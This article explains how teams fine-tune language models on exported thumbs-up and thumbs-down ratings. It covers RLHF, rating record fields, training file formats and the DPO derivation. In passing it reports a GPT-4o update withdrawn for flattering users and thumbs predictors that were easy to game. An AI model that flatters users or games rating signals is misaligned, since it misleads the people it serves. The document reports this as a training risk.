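# Fine-tuning language models on exported user ratings

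## What is fine-tuning on user ratings, and what does it leave out of full RLHF?

Fine-tuning on user ratings adjusts a language model after its release, using its users' judgements of its answers. Many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some occasionally show two answers and ask which is better. A team that runs such a product can store these ratings with the rated conversations, export them and continue training the model on them. The method is a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train ChatGPT and most assistants since.

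### How training changes a model's answers

A language model, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next; the software picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

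π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here π is the model, called the policy in reinforcement learning. Training changes the probabilities it gives to different answers. Suppose customers of a shop ask whether they can return a sale item, and the model gives probability 0.6 to an answer that opens with "Yes" and 0.3 to one that opens with "No". If the software samples in proportion to these probabilities, about 600 of a thousand customers with the same question will read the "Yes" answer and about 300 will read the "No" answer.

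Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers to shift a model's next-token probabilities. The team supplies prompts with answers worth copying, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to reduce the loss −Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁), summed over the tokens of each supplied answer. A token that already had probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to this sum and a token at 0.1 adds 2.30, so the push is strongest where the supplied answer was improbable. Because the probabilities of all next tokens add up to one, raising the supplied token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount. But the loss does not distinguish harmless alternatives from dangerous ones, and it treats a mistaken answer in the file the same as a correct one.

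### The three stages of full RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of full RLHF. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, a model that is now obsolete.

OpenAI first collected demonstrations by hiring about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, giving them detailed written instructions and asking them to write good answers to prompts. SFT on about 13,000 prompts produced a model that followed instructions fairly well. A frozen copy of this model serves as the reference model in the last stage.

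Next came the reward model, a separate network whose only job is to predict how people would rate an answer. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons. The network gives each answer a number r(x, y), and training on the comparisons reduces the loss

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where y_w is the answer the contractor preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 between two scores amounts to a forecast that a contractor would prefer the higher-scored answer 73% of the time. The forecasts are rough, but so is human agreement: the contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models matched the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time.

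The last stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The policy gets a prompt and writes a fresh answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more probable. No person labels anything here. Leaving aside an optional extra term, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

in which π_ref is the reference model and β sets the price of straying from it. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model costs 2.3β; an answer whose probability has not moved costs nothing. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a policy under pressure to raise its score will sooner or later reach text that scores well and reads badly.

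Contractors preferred InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3 itself.

### The shorter route

A support assistant might answer 100,000 chats a month, each with one question and one answer. Users rate 1,400 of them, giving 400 a thumbs up and 1,000 a thumbs down. The other 98,600 chats get no rating.

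The team logs every chat, along with any rating. At the end of the month it exports the 1,400 rated chats and converts them to the format its training method needs. It might run SFT on only the 400 liked answers (filtered SFT), or use all 1,400 with KTO, which learns from individual answers labelled good or bad. DPO, the best-known method of this kind, needs pairs of answers, so it cannot directly use a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. The team then trains once on the fixed file, tests the tuned model against the old one, and deploys it if it does better. The *Evaluation* page in the manual for Open WebUI, a chat interface that organisations can run themselves, describes the start of such a pipeline. The software saves a snapshot of the conversation whenever a user rates an answer. These snapshots are intended for fine-tuning, but that feature is still under development.

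The example's numbers are invented, but the general pattern is plausible. Complaints also outnumber praise on an illustrative dashboard in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), where 5% of interactions get a thumbs up and 10% a thumbs down. Rates in real products vary a great deal. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that on the public website of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot, users liked 2.3% of the bot's messages and disliked 2.2%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a heart-shaped "Love" reaction on roughly 0.1% of messages in the Meta AI assistant.

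### Pairs, single ratings, scores and implicit feedback

The form of the feedback limits what a team can do with it. A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Teams collect pairs by showing users two answers side by side, or build them from a sibling response, which is another answer to the same prompt from a regeneration or a second model. A pair shows only which answer was preferred. Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, and sometimes both are wrong.

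A single rating labels one answer without comparing it to another. All 1,400 thumbs in the support example are single ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that providers generally get this kind of data for free, but that RLHF does not directly apply to it. The pairwise reward model above does have this limitation, but Han and colleagues avoided it by training their reward model as a yes-or-no classifier that estimates the chance of a Love reaction.

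Scalar scores, such as one to five stars, were nearly useless as a measure of translation quality on eBay, even though they look richer than thumbs up or down. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, analysed 148,000 star ratings of 69,412 machine-translated product titles. Half of the titles had five stars. On a sample of 1,000 titles, the users' average ratings showed no correlation with the scores of three bilingual experts (−0.05). The experts hardly agreed with one another either (Fleiss' kappa was 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the problem may be as much the task of grading a string of keywords as the shoppers.

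A team infers implicit feedback from what users do or say after an answer, such as regenerating it, editing it, saying thanks or complaining. The eBay researchers used this kind of feedback to improve their translation system after star ratings had failed to. They logged which translated titles shoppers clicked on in search results and scored each title by how well its words matched the shopper's query. Han and colleagues call the Love reaction implicit, but users have to press and hold a message to leave one, so it is a deliberate rating, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

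### What drops out, and why teams accept it

The most obvious thing missing is a reward model, which can score new answers. The 1,400 thumbs apply only to the answers that users rated. If the tuned model writes "14 days" where the old answer had "30 days", the new sentence has no label, and a reward model would supply one. The team could also use a reward model to test new versions. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the Love classifier's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions among live users, so Han and colleagues could spot a version that users would like less before releasing it. This shows that the ratings are regular enough for a reward model to predict, whatever algorithm trains the policy. A team that fine-tunes directly on ratings has the same regularity in its data but no reward model that can use it.

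Fine-tuning on exported ratings also leaves out fresh sampling. In full RLHF, the policy keeps generating new answers during training, and the reward model can penalise new faults as they appear, at least those it can detect. An exported file contains only answers generated before tuning began. If tuning introduces a new fault, users' ratings of it won't be available until the next export at the earliest. Teams can partly make up for this by repeating the whole cycle. Williams and colleagues did so in simulation, collecting new thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on the latest model before each round of KTO.

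User ratings also lack trained annotators. OpenAI's contractors had an onboarding process, a shared chat room for questions and instructions to weigh truthfulness and possible harm. A customer who presses thumbs down has read no guidelines. She may mean that the answer was wrong, or that she dislikes the shop's returns policy, which the assistant described correctly. Kreutzer and colleagues had the same worry about their star ratings, which might have reflected the product, its photograph or the whole transaction.

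On this last point the loss is arguable, because annotators can misjudge what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues conceded this about their contractors, who had not written most of the prompts. Users know what they wanted, but whether they can tell that they got it depends on the task, and this matters more than whether the rater is paid. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with small models that trained every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. In a shopping task, the user knew how the purchase had turned out, and the better methods of reading reactions kept most failures out of the training data. In a customer-service task, the customer saw only the conversation and not the database behind it, and 80% of the attempts selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The experiment used implicit signals,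 but the same customer would have known no more about the outcome when giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Teams accept these drawbacks largely because of cost. Lambert puts a small contract for preference data at about $500,000 over six weeks, and much of the early data will probably be discarded. Computing is expensive too. One iteration of Meta's training on Love reactions occupied 256 H100 processors for one to two days. PPO as OpenAI ran it also needs four networks (the policy, the reference model, the reward model and one that estimates expected reward), whereas filtered SFT needs only the policy. The support team already owns its 1,400 ratings, which come from real customers with real questions. But 1,400 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings without explanations are no substitute for tens of thousands of careful rankings, so the saving is easy to overstate. Fine-tuning on exported ratings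 makes most sense for a team that wants to adapt a model to one job after someone else has put it through full RLHF.

### From self-feeding chatbots to thumbs buttons

Researchers tried to train chatbots on conversations with their users before the present assistants existed. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated from each message whether its partner was satisfied. If so, the partner's message became a new example of what to say; if not, the bot asked what it should have said and learned to predict the reply. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, adding this data raised the bot's accuracy at picking the right response out of 20 from 30.3% to 39.7%, but with 131,000 examples the gain shrank to 1.6 points. Training the smaller system on the bot's own responses lowered its accuracy, to 22.7% even when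 the researchers kept only responses that a classifier had judged satisfying. This was a discouraging result for an early form of filtered SFT, although a small model that ranks ready-made chit-chat is a poor guide to current systems. In August 2022 Meta put *BlenderBot 3* (2022) on a public website with thumbs and a menu of reasons for disliking a message. Xu and colleagues trained a successor on the resulting conversations and feedback, with the help of a reward model, and evaluators judged 94.4% of its responses good, against 85.3% for the original. OpenAI asked for feedback through the interface when it launched ChatGPT that November, and thumbs soon became a familiar part of mass-market assistants. Thumbs have also been used in full RLHF, with mixed results. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, whose training had used thumbs as one of its rewards, because it flattered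 users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on Meta's conversational models, reports that predictors of thumbs were too easy to game as a direct target for reinforcement learning, partly because users tend to give a thumbs up while saying goodbye. Meta now uses these predictors only as additional scores when it ranks candidate answers. Leaving out reinforcement learning removes some of the pressure to exploit such quirks, but any file exported from the same buttons still contains them.

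## What does a rating record contain, and how does it become training data?

To train a model on a thumbs up, a team needs the rating, the model's input and output, and a few facts about the user who gave the rating.

In one chat from the support example, a customer asks on 3 October whether she can return a sale item. The software looks up the shop's returns policy and puts it before her question, and the model answers "Yes, within 30 days." She presses the regenerate button, gets "Yes, within 14 days, with the receipt", and gives this second answer a thumbs up. Her rating is right because the shop cut the return period for sale items from 30 days to 14 on 1 October.

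### The fields of a usable record

| Field | What a team cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| Full context: system prompt, earlier messages, retrieved documents | Train the model on the prompt it actually answered |
| Exact answer, including any tool calls | Attach the rating to the words that earned it |
| Model version and sampling settings | Tell an old model's faults from the current one's, or reproduce the answer |
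| Rating, on its original scale | Move the line between good and bad later |
| Reason or comment | Separate wrong answers from unwelcome ones |
| Time | Match the answer to the policy then in force, or test on later chats |
| Pseudonymous user ID | Allow for harsh and lenient raters, or keep one person's chats on one side of the test split |
| Sibling responses, with their text | Build preference pairs |
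| Whether the user saw the siblings | Tell a comparison from a verdict on one answer |

The system prompt in the first row is the operator's standing instruction to the model, such as "answer only questions about orders and returns". Missing context probably does the most damage, because the training file still looks complete. If the export drops the returns policy, the prompt contains only the customer's question, and training makes "14 days" more probable even though nothing in the prompt supports it. The model learns to state return periods from memory, and it may keep doing so after the shop changes its policy again. A customer who liked "30 days" in September and one who liked "14 days" in October both approved of an answer that matched the policy document at the time. Without the documents, the two records train the model to give conflicting answers to the same question.

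Many products store fewer fields than the table lists. Adobe's *Feedbacks* describes a documentation chatbot's ratings table, with columns for the question, a standardised form of the question, the answer, the thumb, an optional comment and the time of the last change. A manager can read complaints in it, but it has no column for the model version, the retrieved documents or any sibling. The export format also affects which fields are kept. According to UVA Research Computing's *Data Management*, a chat saved from Open WebUI as plain text keeps only the prompts and the model's output, while the JSON version adds timestamps, model, version and message IDs.

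Some systems store the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating separately from the chat. Langfuse's *User Feedback* describes a set-up in which the server gives each answer a trace ID, which identifies the log of that request, and the browser sends the rating back with the same ID. The server can later add other outcomes to the log, such as whether the customer's support ticket closed or went to a human agent. These outcomes are useful when users cannot tell whether the assistant succeeded. A rating stored this way is useful for training only with its log, so if the company deletes its logs after 30 days, it has to export them before then.

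### What Open WebUI saves

Open WebUI copies the chat into the rating record instead. As Baek, Hussain and colleagues explain in *Open WebUI* (2025), the software stores all interaction data locally and lets a user put one question to several models at once, which produces siblings without any regenerating. In the source code of Open WebUI, the record of our customer's thumb would look roughly like this, with invented values and a few housekeeping fields left out:

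```json
{
  "user_id": "u-208",
  "data": {"rating": 1, "model_id": "support-v7",
           "sibling_model_ids": ["support-v7"],
           "reason": null, "comment": null},
  "meta": {"arena": false, "chat_id": "c-5512",
           "message_id": "m-4", "tags": ["returns"]},
  "snapshot": {"chat": "(the conversation)"},
  "created_at": 1791021600,
  "updated_at": 1791021600
}
```

This covers most of the table above. The snapshot is the most useful part because it preserves the conversation as it stood when she rated it. But the code defines no separate field for the system prompt, the retrieved documents or the sampling settings, so they are saved only if the snapshot contains them. A team should check a few real records for them before collecting thousands.

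The sibling field lists models, not messages. Here the same model wrote both answers, so the field only repeats that model's name. A team that wants the words "within 30 days" has to look in the snapshot. No field records whether the customer read the other answer.

If a user changes a rating, the software overwrites the old one and updates the second timestamp. The user ID can identify the user because the same database links it to a name and an email address, so the team should replace it with a random code before the file leaves the server.

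Only an administrator can export everyone's ratings. owui_client's *evaluations*, a reference for a Python client, distinguishes the ordinary list of ratings from an export with complete data. In Open WebUI's code, only the complete record includes the snapshot. Portkey, which sells monitoring tools for AI applications, publishes a short script that fetches this export, keeps only ratings of +1 and −1, and joins the chat ID and message ID into one key. The script then forwards the ratings and their metadata without the conversation text, so the result can feed a dashboard but can't be used for training.

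### Why a thumb is not a vote between two answers

Open WebUI also ranks models by their ratings, and it treats a thumb on one answer as a comparison with its sibling. Suppose a second model had written the "30 days" answer. The customer rated only the "14 days" answer, and Open WebUI's manual explains that the software writes nothing to the sibling, but the leaderboard would still count the second model as having lost to the first. If she had given a thumbs down, it would have counted the second model as the winner. If one model wrote both answers, its score does not move, but its counts of wins and losses each go up by one. The code for a single model's activity chart counts every thumb as a win or a loss, even if there was no sibling.

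A thumbs up means that an answer was good enough for this user. If s(a) is her private score for answer a and t is the score above which she presses the button, her thumbs up shows that s(a) > t. A preference pair records that she scored one answer above another, s(a) > s(b), which we can't infer from a single thumbs up.

Suppose each answer has an 80% chance of satisfying the customer, regardless of which model writes it or whether the other answer would satisfy her. When she gives one answer a thumbs up, the leaderboard counts the other as a loss, even though it would also have satisfied her 80% of the time. A thumbs down is better evidence under these assumptions, because calling the other answer the winner is right 80% of the time. But real models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the "winner" is often just as bad as the answer she rejected.

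In a side-by-side vote, the person sees both answers and compares them directly by choosing between them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes a collection of 128,287 such votes, in which a win scores 1, a loss 0 and a tie 0.5. The tie button matters as much as the layout because it lets someone report that both answers are fine. Open WebUI tries to get the same information by asking users, in its manual, to upvote only the message they think is best, but few users will have read that page.

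Thumbs ratings can still yield sound preference pairs. If the same customer gives one answer a thumbs up and another answer to the same prompt a thumbs down, she prefers the first. Open WebUI's optional arena mode picks a model at random for each message, so a team can compare models by the share of thumbs up each receives, without making up head-to-head comparisons between answers. This ranks the models but produces no pairs to train on.

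### One chat in several file formats

Before writing any training file, the team has to cut the conversation at the rated answer. Everything before that answer is the prompt. The team has to remove anything after it, such as the customer's "thanks", or the model will train on a prompt that contains a reaction to the answer it is supposed to write.

TRL, an open-source training library from the company Hugging Face, has a format for each kind of rating. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types* calls single ratings "unpaired preference" data and preference pairs simply "preference" data. The customer's chat gives one line in each format:

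```json
{"prompt": "Policy: sale items 14 days, with receipt. Question: Can I return a sale item?",
 "completion": "Yes, within 14 days, with the receipt.",
 "label": true}

{"prompt": "Policy: sale items 14 days, with receipt. Question: Can I return a sale item?",
 "chosen": "Yes, within 14 days, with the receipt.",
 "rejected": "Yes, within 30 days."}
```

The first line records what she did. The second adds a guess that she regenerated because the first answer was worse. We know the guess is correct here only because the policy document confirms it.

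Hosted services format the same content differently. Below, PROMPT stands for the system prompt, policy and question, and A14 and A30 stand for the two answers. In a real file, each is a structured message with a role and text.

```text
OpenAI and Together AI:
{"input": {"messages": [PROMPT]},
 "preferred_output": [A14],
 "non_preferred_output": [A30]}

Gemini:
{"contents": [PROMPT],
 "completions": [{"score": 1, "completion": A14},
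                 {"score": 0, "completion": A30}]}
```

A file formatted for one service needs some changes before another will accept it. Together AI requires exactly one assistant message in each output, and OpenAI trains only on the last assistant message. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* requires the context to end with a user's message, which catches conversations cut in the wrong place. It puts the system prompt in a separate field and accepts only text. AWS's *DPO*, the guide to Amazon's service, accepts either prompt, chosen and rejected fields like TRL's or two complete message lists with the same system message.

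Long prompts can exceed length limits and make training more expensive. With LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, Together splits the context window between the two answers, so a model with a 32,000-token window has 16,000 tokens for each side. AWS cuts off sequences that exceed the chosen maximum. A team with long retrieved documents should count their tokens before uploading the data. Google charges for the prompt twice because each pair contains two answers to it, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. A 3,000-token policy and question with two 100-token answers is therefore billed as 6,200 tokens on each pass through the data.

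None of these pair formats has a field for the user, the time, the reason for the preference or its strength. Gemini's score can only be zero or one, so five stars against four is recorded the same way as five stars against one. The team should therefore keep the raw records and treat the training files generated from them as disposable.

### Conversions and the errors they introduce

TRL has a function that converts pairs to single ratings by splitting each pair into two lines and labeling the chosen answer true and the rejected one false. Because a pair records only which answer was preferred, Hugging Face recommends first checking each answer on an absolute scale, for instance with a reward model. According to Hugging Face's *Data Utilities*, the function also copies every extra column to both lines. If a column called "model" names the author of the chosen answer, the rejected answer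 gets the wrong author.

Turning pairs into SFT examples is just as easy and has the same flaw. The script keeps the chosen answer and throws away the rejected one. OpenAI, Together and Google all recommend or describe SFT on the preferred answers followed by preference training. If a customer picked the better of two wrong answers, SFT teaches the model that wrong answer, without the rejected one to show what was better about it.

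TRL has no function for converting single ratings to pairs, and Hugging Face marks this conversion as unavailable. A team can write its own script, and has a strong incentive to, because most hosted preference services accept only pairs. There are several ways to do the conversion, and each requires an assumption about what users meant.

**Stars into pairs.** Suppose two customers ask the same question, and one gives her answer five stars while the other gives his three. A script could mark the five-star answer as chosen. But a rating r reflects both the quality of the answer, q, and the generosity of the rater, b. Ignoring random noise, the difference between the two ratings is

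r₁ − r₂ = (q₁ − q₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

If one person rated both answers, b₁ equals b₂ and the second bracket is zero. If two people rated them, the bracket remains, and an answer rated by a generous customer can score higher than a better answer rated by a harsh one. Subtracting each person's average rating helps, but only for people who have rated many answers. If someone has left only one rating, their average equals that rating, so the subtraction always gives zero.

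A script that pairs one customer's thumbs up with another's thumbs down can combine answers to different questions. The problem is worse when the questions only look alike. Two customers may both ask whether they can return a coat, but if one bought hers last week and the other two months ago, "yes" may be right for the first and wrong for the second. The pair holds only one prompt, so one answer is attached to a question it wasn't written for. Identical answers cause a different problem. If one customer likes "No, sale items are final" and another hates it, the script can produce a pair with the same text on both sides, or two pairs, one favoring that answer and the other rejecting it.

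Matching also gives popular questions extra weight. If forty customers ask about sale returns and leave 10 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down, matching every liked answer with every disliked one produces 300 pairs. Those forty ratings could then outweigh the rest of the month's data. Capping the number of pairs per question or using each answer only once reduces this imbalance.

**A regeneration may not be a rejection.** Langfuse lists retries as an example of implicit feedback and warns that such signals are ambiguous. Our customer regenerated because she doubted the answer. Others want a shorter version, a second opinion or a different joke, or their connection dropped halfway through. Labeling the last answer "chosen" is just as risky, because some people stop regenerating when they give up. A thumbs up on the new answer makes it more plausible that the user rejected the old one, but it doesn't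 show that the old one was bad. Before using any unrated regenerations, the team could have someone read a hundred of them and count how often the later answer is better.

**User edits.** When a shop employee corrects a draft before sending it, the edited text can serve as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one. The edit shows where the draft fell short, but it may also add facts that only the employee knew. If she changes the draft to "Yes, within 14 days. I'll keep the blue one for you until Saturday", the model learns to make promises about stock it has no information about. The script should drop edits that introduce names, dates or other details absent from the prompt. It also has to distinguish edited answers from edited questions. If a user rewrites her question and sends it again, the two answers belong to different prompts and should not be paired.

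**Ties.** A format with one chosen and one rejected answer cannot express a tie. Dropping the tie is usually better than choosing a winner at random, which would teach the model a preference nobody had. It also fits AWS's advice that the two answers should differ meaningfully in quality. If the interface distinguishes "both good" from "both bad", the team can keep the information as two single ratings with the same label. The team should also record how many ties it dropped, because a high share means that users mostly see little difference between the answers.

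Repeated exports can create duplicate records. Portkey's script selects records by the time of their last update, so if a customer changes her rating between exports, the record appears in both, possibly with opposite thumbs. The team identifies the repeat by its combined chat and message ID and keeps the newer version. Long chats also cause repetition. Five rated answers in one conversation produce five records whose prompts overlap heavily. Training on the full text of each record would repeat the early answers up to five times, including any that nobody liked. Training only on the rated answer in each record avoids this.

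### Splitting the data before pairing it

The team has to hold back some ratings to test the tuned model. The usual shortcut of shuffling the rows and setting aside a tenth of them inflates the test results when the data are user ratings. One customer may have asked three versions of her question, with two ending up in the training file and one in the test file. A matched pair in the test file may contain an answer that also appears in ten training pairs. The model then does well partly because it was trained on the same or similar material.

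It is safer to keep all of a user's records in either the training set or the test set, and to draw the test data from a later period. The split has to come before any matching, or some pairs will have one member in each set. A setting that takes only a fraction, such as the optional validation ratio in AWS's service, doesn't let the team specify which chats belong together, so the team should split the data itself.

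Splitting strictly by both user and time leaves much of a small log unused. Suppose the support team trains on ratings from 80% of its users in the first three weeks of the month, and tests on ratings from the other 20% in the last week. If ratings arrive evenly, 840 of the 1,400 ratings go to training and 70 to testing, and the other 490 go unused. The team might do better to train on the whole month and test on new users from the next one.

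### Where a team can train on such data now

OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service, according to its published timeline. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations new to fine-tuning, and on 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on 14 January, together with every model tuned from them, so a model tuned from either on the last permitted day would have about a week of ordinary service. A team with a file in OpenAI's format can reuse it with Together, whose format has the same three main fields.

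Google still offers preference tuning. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its example code and recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Newer models may not support it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026 without mentioning preference tuning, so a team should check the list of supported models before it builds preference pairs.

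Together AI and Amazon SageMaker AI both support direct preference optimization (DPO), and SageMaker's sample code uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Amazon also supports DPO on its own Nova models. Nova's DPO training files have the same layout as its supervised fine-tuning files, except that the last assistant turn holds both a preferred and a non-preferred answer.

None of the four companies' preference formats accepts the support team's 1,400 thumbs ratings as they stand. Google lists thumbs among the signals a preference dataset can capture, but its file format still requires two answers to every prompt. Together tells customers with only one answer per prompt to use SFT instead, which here would mean filtered SFT on the 400 liked answers. TRL's KTO trainer could use all 1,400 ratings, but Hugging Face lists the trainer as experimental. The team would also need an open-weight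 model and the hardware to train it.

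## How can a model learn from pairs of answers without a reward model?

Most services that accept preference pairs train on them with DPO. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept the goal of full RLHF, a high score at a limited distance from the reference model, but used the language model's own probabilities to compute the scores instead of a separate model. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small and old by now, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text and matched or beat it at summarising and single-turn dialogue.

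### From a user's choice to a loss

The derivation starts from an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every answer a hidden score r(x, y) and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(user prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT rested on the same formula. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing, because only the gap enters the formula.

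Suppose for a moment that the scores are known. Some algebra shows that the quantity full RLHF maximises, the average score minus the drift penalty, equals a constant minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero only when they are identical, so π* is the best policy. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible answers. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one.

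In the returns example, suppose the reference model gives "14 days" a probability of 0.3, "30 days" 0.6 and everything else 0.1, and that "14 days" scores 1 and the rest score 0. With β = 1, we get the best policy by multiplying 0.3 by e and then rescaling the three numbers to sum to 1, which gives "14 days" a probability of 0.54. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability of "14 days" rises above 0.999.

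A language model can write far too many answers for anyone to compute Z(x), so PPO has to approach the best policy by sampling. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the score instead:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Apart from the last term, an answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the best policy makes it than the reference model does. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two such scores. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both scores contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can calculate. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π*, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the user's actual choice, gives the DPO loss:

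loss = −log σ( β × margin )

margin = log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

As before, y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one. The margin is how much training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's.

DPO cannot learn from a lone thumbs up because Z(x) cancels only when one answer is compared with another to the same question. This is another reason not to pair answers to different questions. Their Z terms differ and would not cancel, but the training software computes the loss as if they had.

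### One pair, worked through

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −45. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. After some training, the policy's log-probabilities are −38 and −49. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 4, so the margin is 6. With β = 0.1, the loss is now −log σ(0.6) = 0.437. The chosen answer has become about 7 times more likely and the rejected one about 55 times less likely.

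The reference model already favoured the chosen answer here, but the loss still began at 0.693, as it does for every pair, because it depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model. Training can therefore lower the loss considerably while the rejected answer remains more likely than the chosen one. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that after DPO, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. The loss also doesn't depend on which answer moved. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 7, the margin would also be 6.

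The gradient, which tells the optimiser how to change the model's weights, is

−β × σ( −β × margin ) × [ ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) ]

Minimizing this loss raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. If both answers open with "Yes, within", those tokens add the same amount to both terms in brackets and cancel, so training starts at the first word where the answers differ. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer would train on the opening too.

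The middle factor sets the strength of the push. In the example it is 0.5 at the start and 0.35 at a margin of 6, and it would fall to 0.05 by a margin of 30. If training on other pairs had lowered this pair's margin to −6, the factor would be 0.65. Training therefore focuses on pairs that the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate without this weighting. The weighting has a drawback with production ratings, though. When a customer presses the wrong button, her rating usually conflicts with the rest of the data, so her mistaken pair gets one of the strongest pushes.

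Beta (β) sets how large a margin corresponds to a given strength of preference. If 90% of users would choose the first answer, the average loss is lowest where β × margin = log 9, or about 2.2. That is a margin of 22 at β = 0.1 and of 2.2 at β = 1, so a small beta lets the model move much further from the reference. A larger beta makes the gradient larger at the first step, but it restrains the model because the gradient shrinks sooner as the margin grows. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) gives a range from 0 to 2 and suggests starting around 1, although its own sample code uses 0.1.

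### What DPO takes for granted

Bradley-Terry gives each answer a single score that applies to every user. Suppose 60% of customers prefer a short answer and 40% prefer one with step-by-step instructions, and the reference model writes each half the time. The formula treats this split as a small gap in quality, log 1.5, and DPO's best policy multiplies the odds of the short answer by 1.5 to the power 1/β. The model would write the short answer 60% of the time at β = 1, but 98% of the time at β = 0.1, where the customers who prefer step-by-step instructions would almost never get them.

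Groups with different tastes can also produce majorities that no set of scores can reproduce. If a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If the data compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, as if nobody had a preference. In its guide, OpenAI asks for consistent ordering in the training pairs, so that A beats C if A beats B and B beats C. A company can require this of its annotators, but the cycle here arises even though every user's ranking is consistent.

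Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit in such cases recovers the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, with each pair of answers weighted by how often they are compared in the data. They studied reward model training, but DPO's loss has the same form. In an export, these weights depend on which answers the old model wrote and which users rated them.

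Pukdee and colleagues also showed that Bradley-Terry fits perfectly whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt come from two independent draws. A script that matches every liked answer with every disliked answer to the same question in effect makes independent draws, so its pairs fit the model perfectly even though no user compared the answers. For such pairs, a good fit is not evidence that users share a preference.

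The Bradley-Terry model assumes that users disagree often about two nearly equal answers and seldom when one is much better. But misclicks are equally likely in both cases, and so is a habit of picking the answer on the left. An interface with no tie button also adds random choices from users who have no preference.

Even with perfectly behaved users, a log contains few votes per pair, often only one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one answer wins every comparison in the data, no finite gap in scores is large enough, and DPO's optimum gives the loser a probability of zero whatever the value of beta. This can easily happen by chance: if 80% of users prefer an answer, three users will all choose it about half the time. The paper argues that full RLHF suffers less from the same ratings,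 because reward models in practice underfit and never assign infinite scores. DPO runs stop well before the theoretical limit, so the length of training partly controls how far the model moves from its starting point, which beta was supposed to control.

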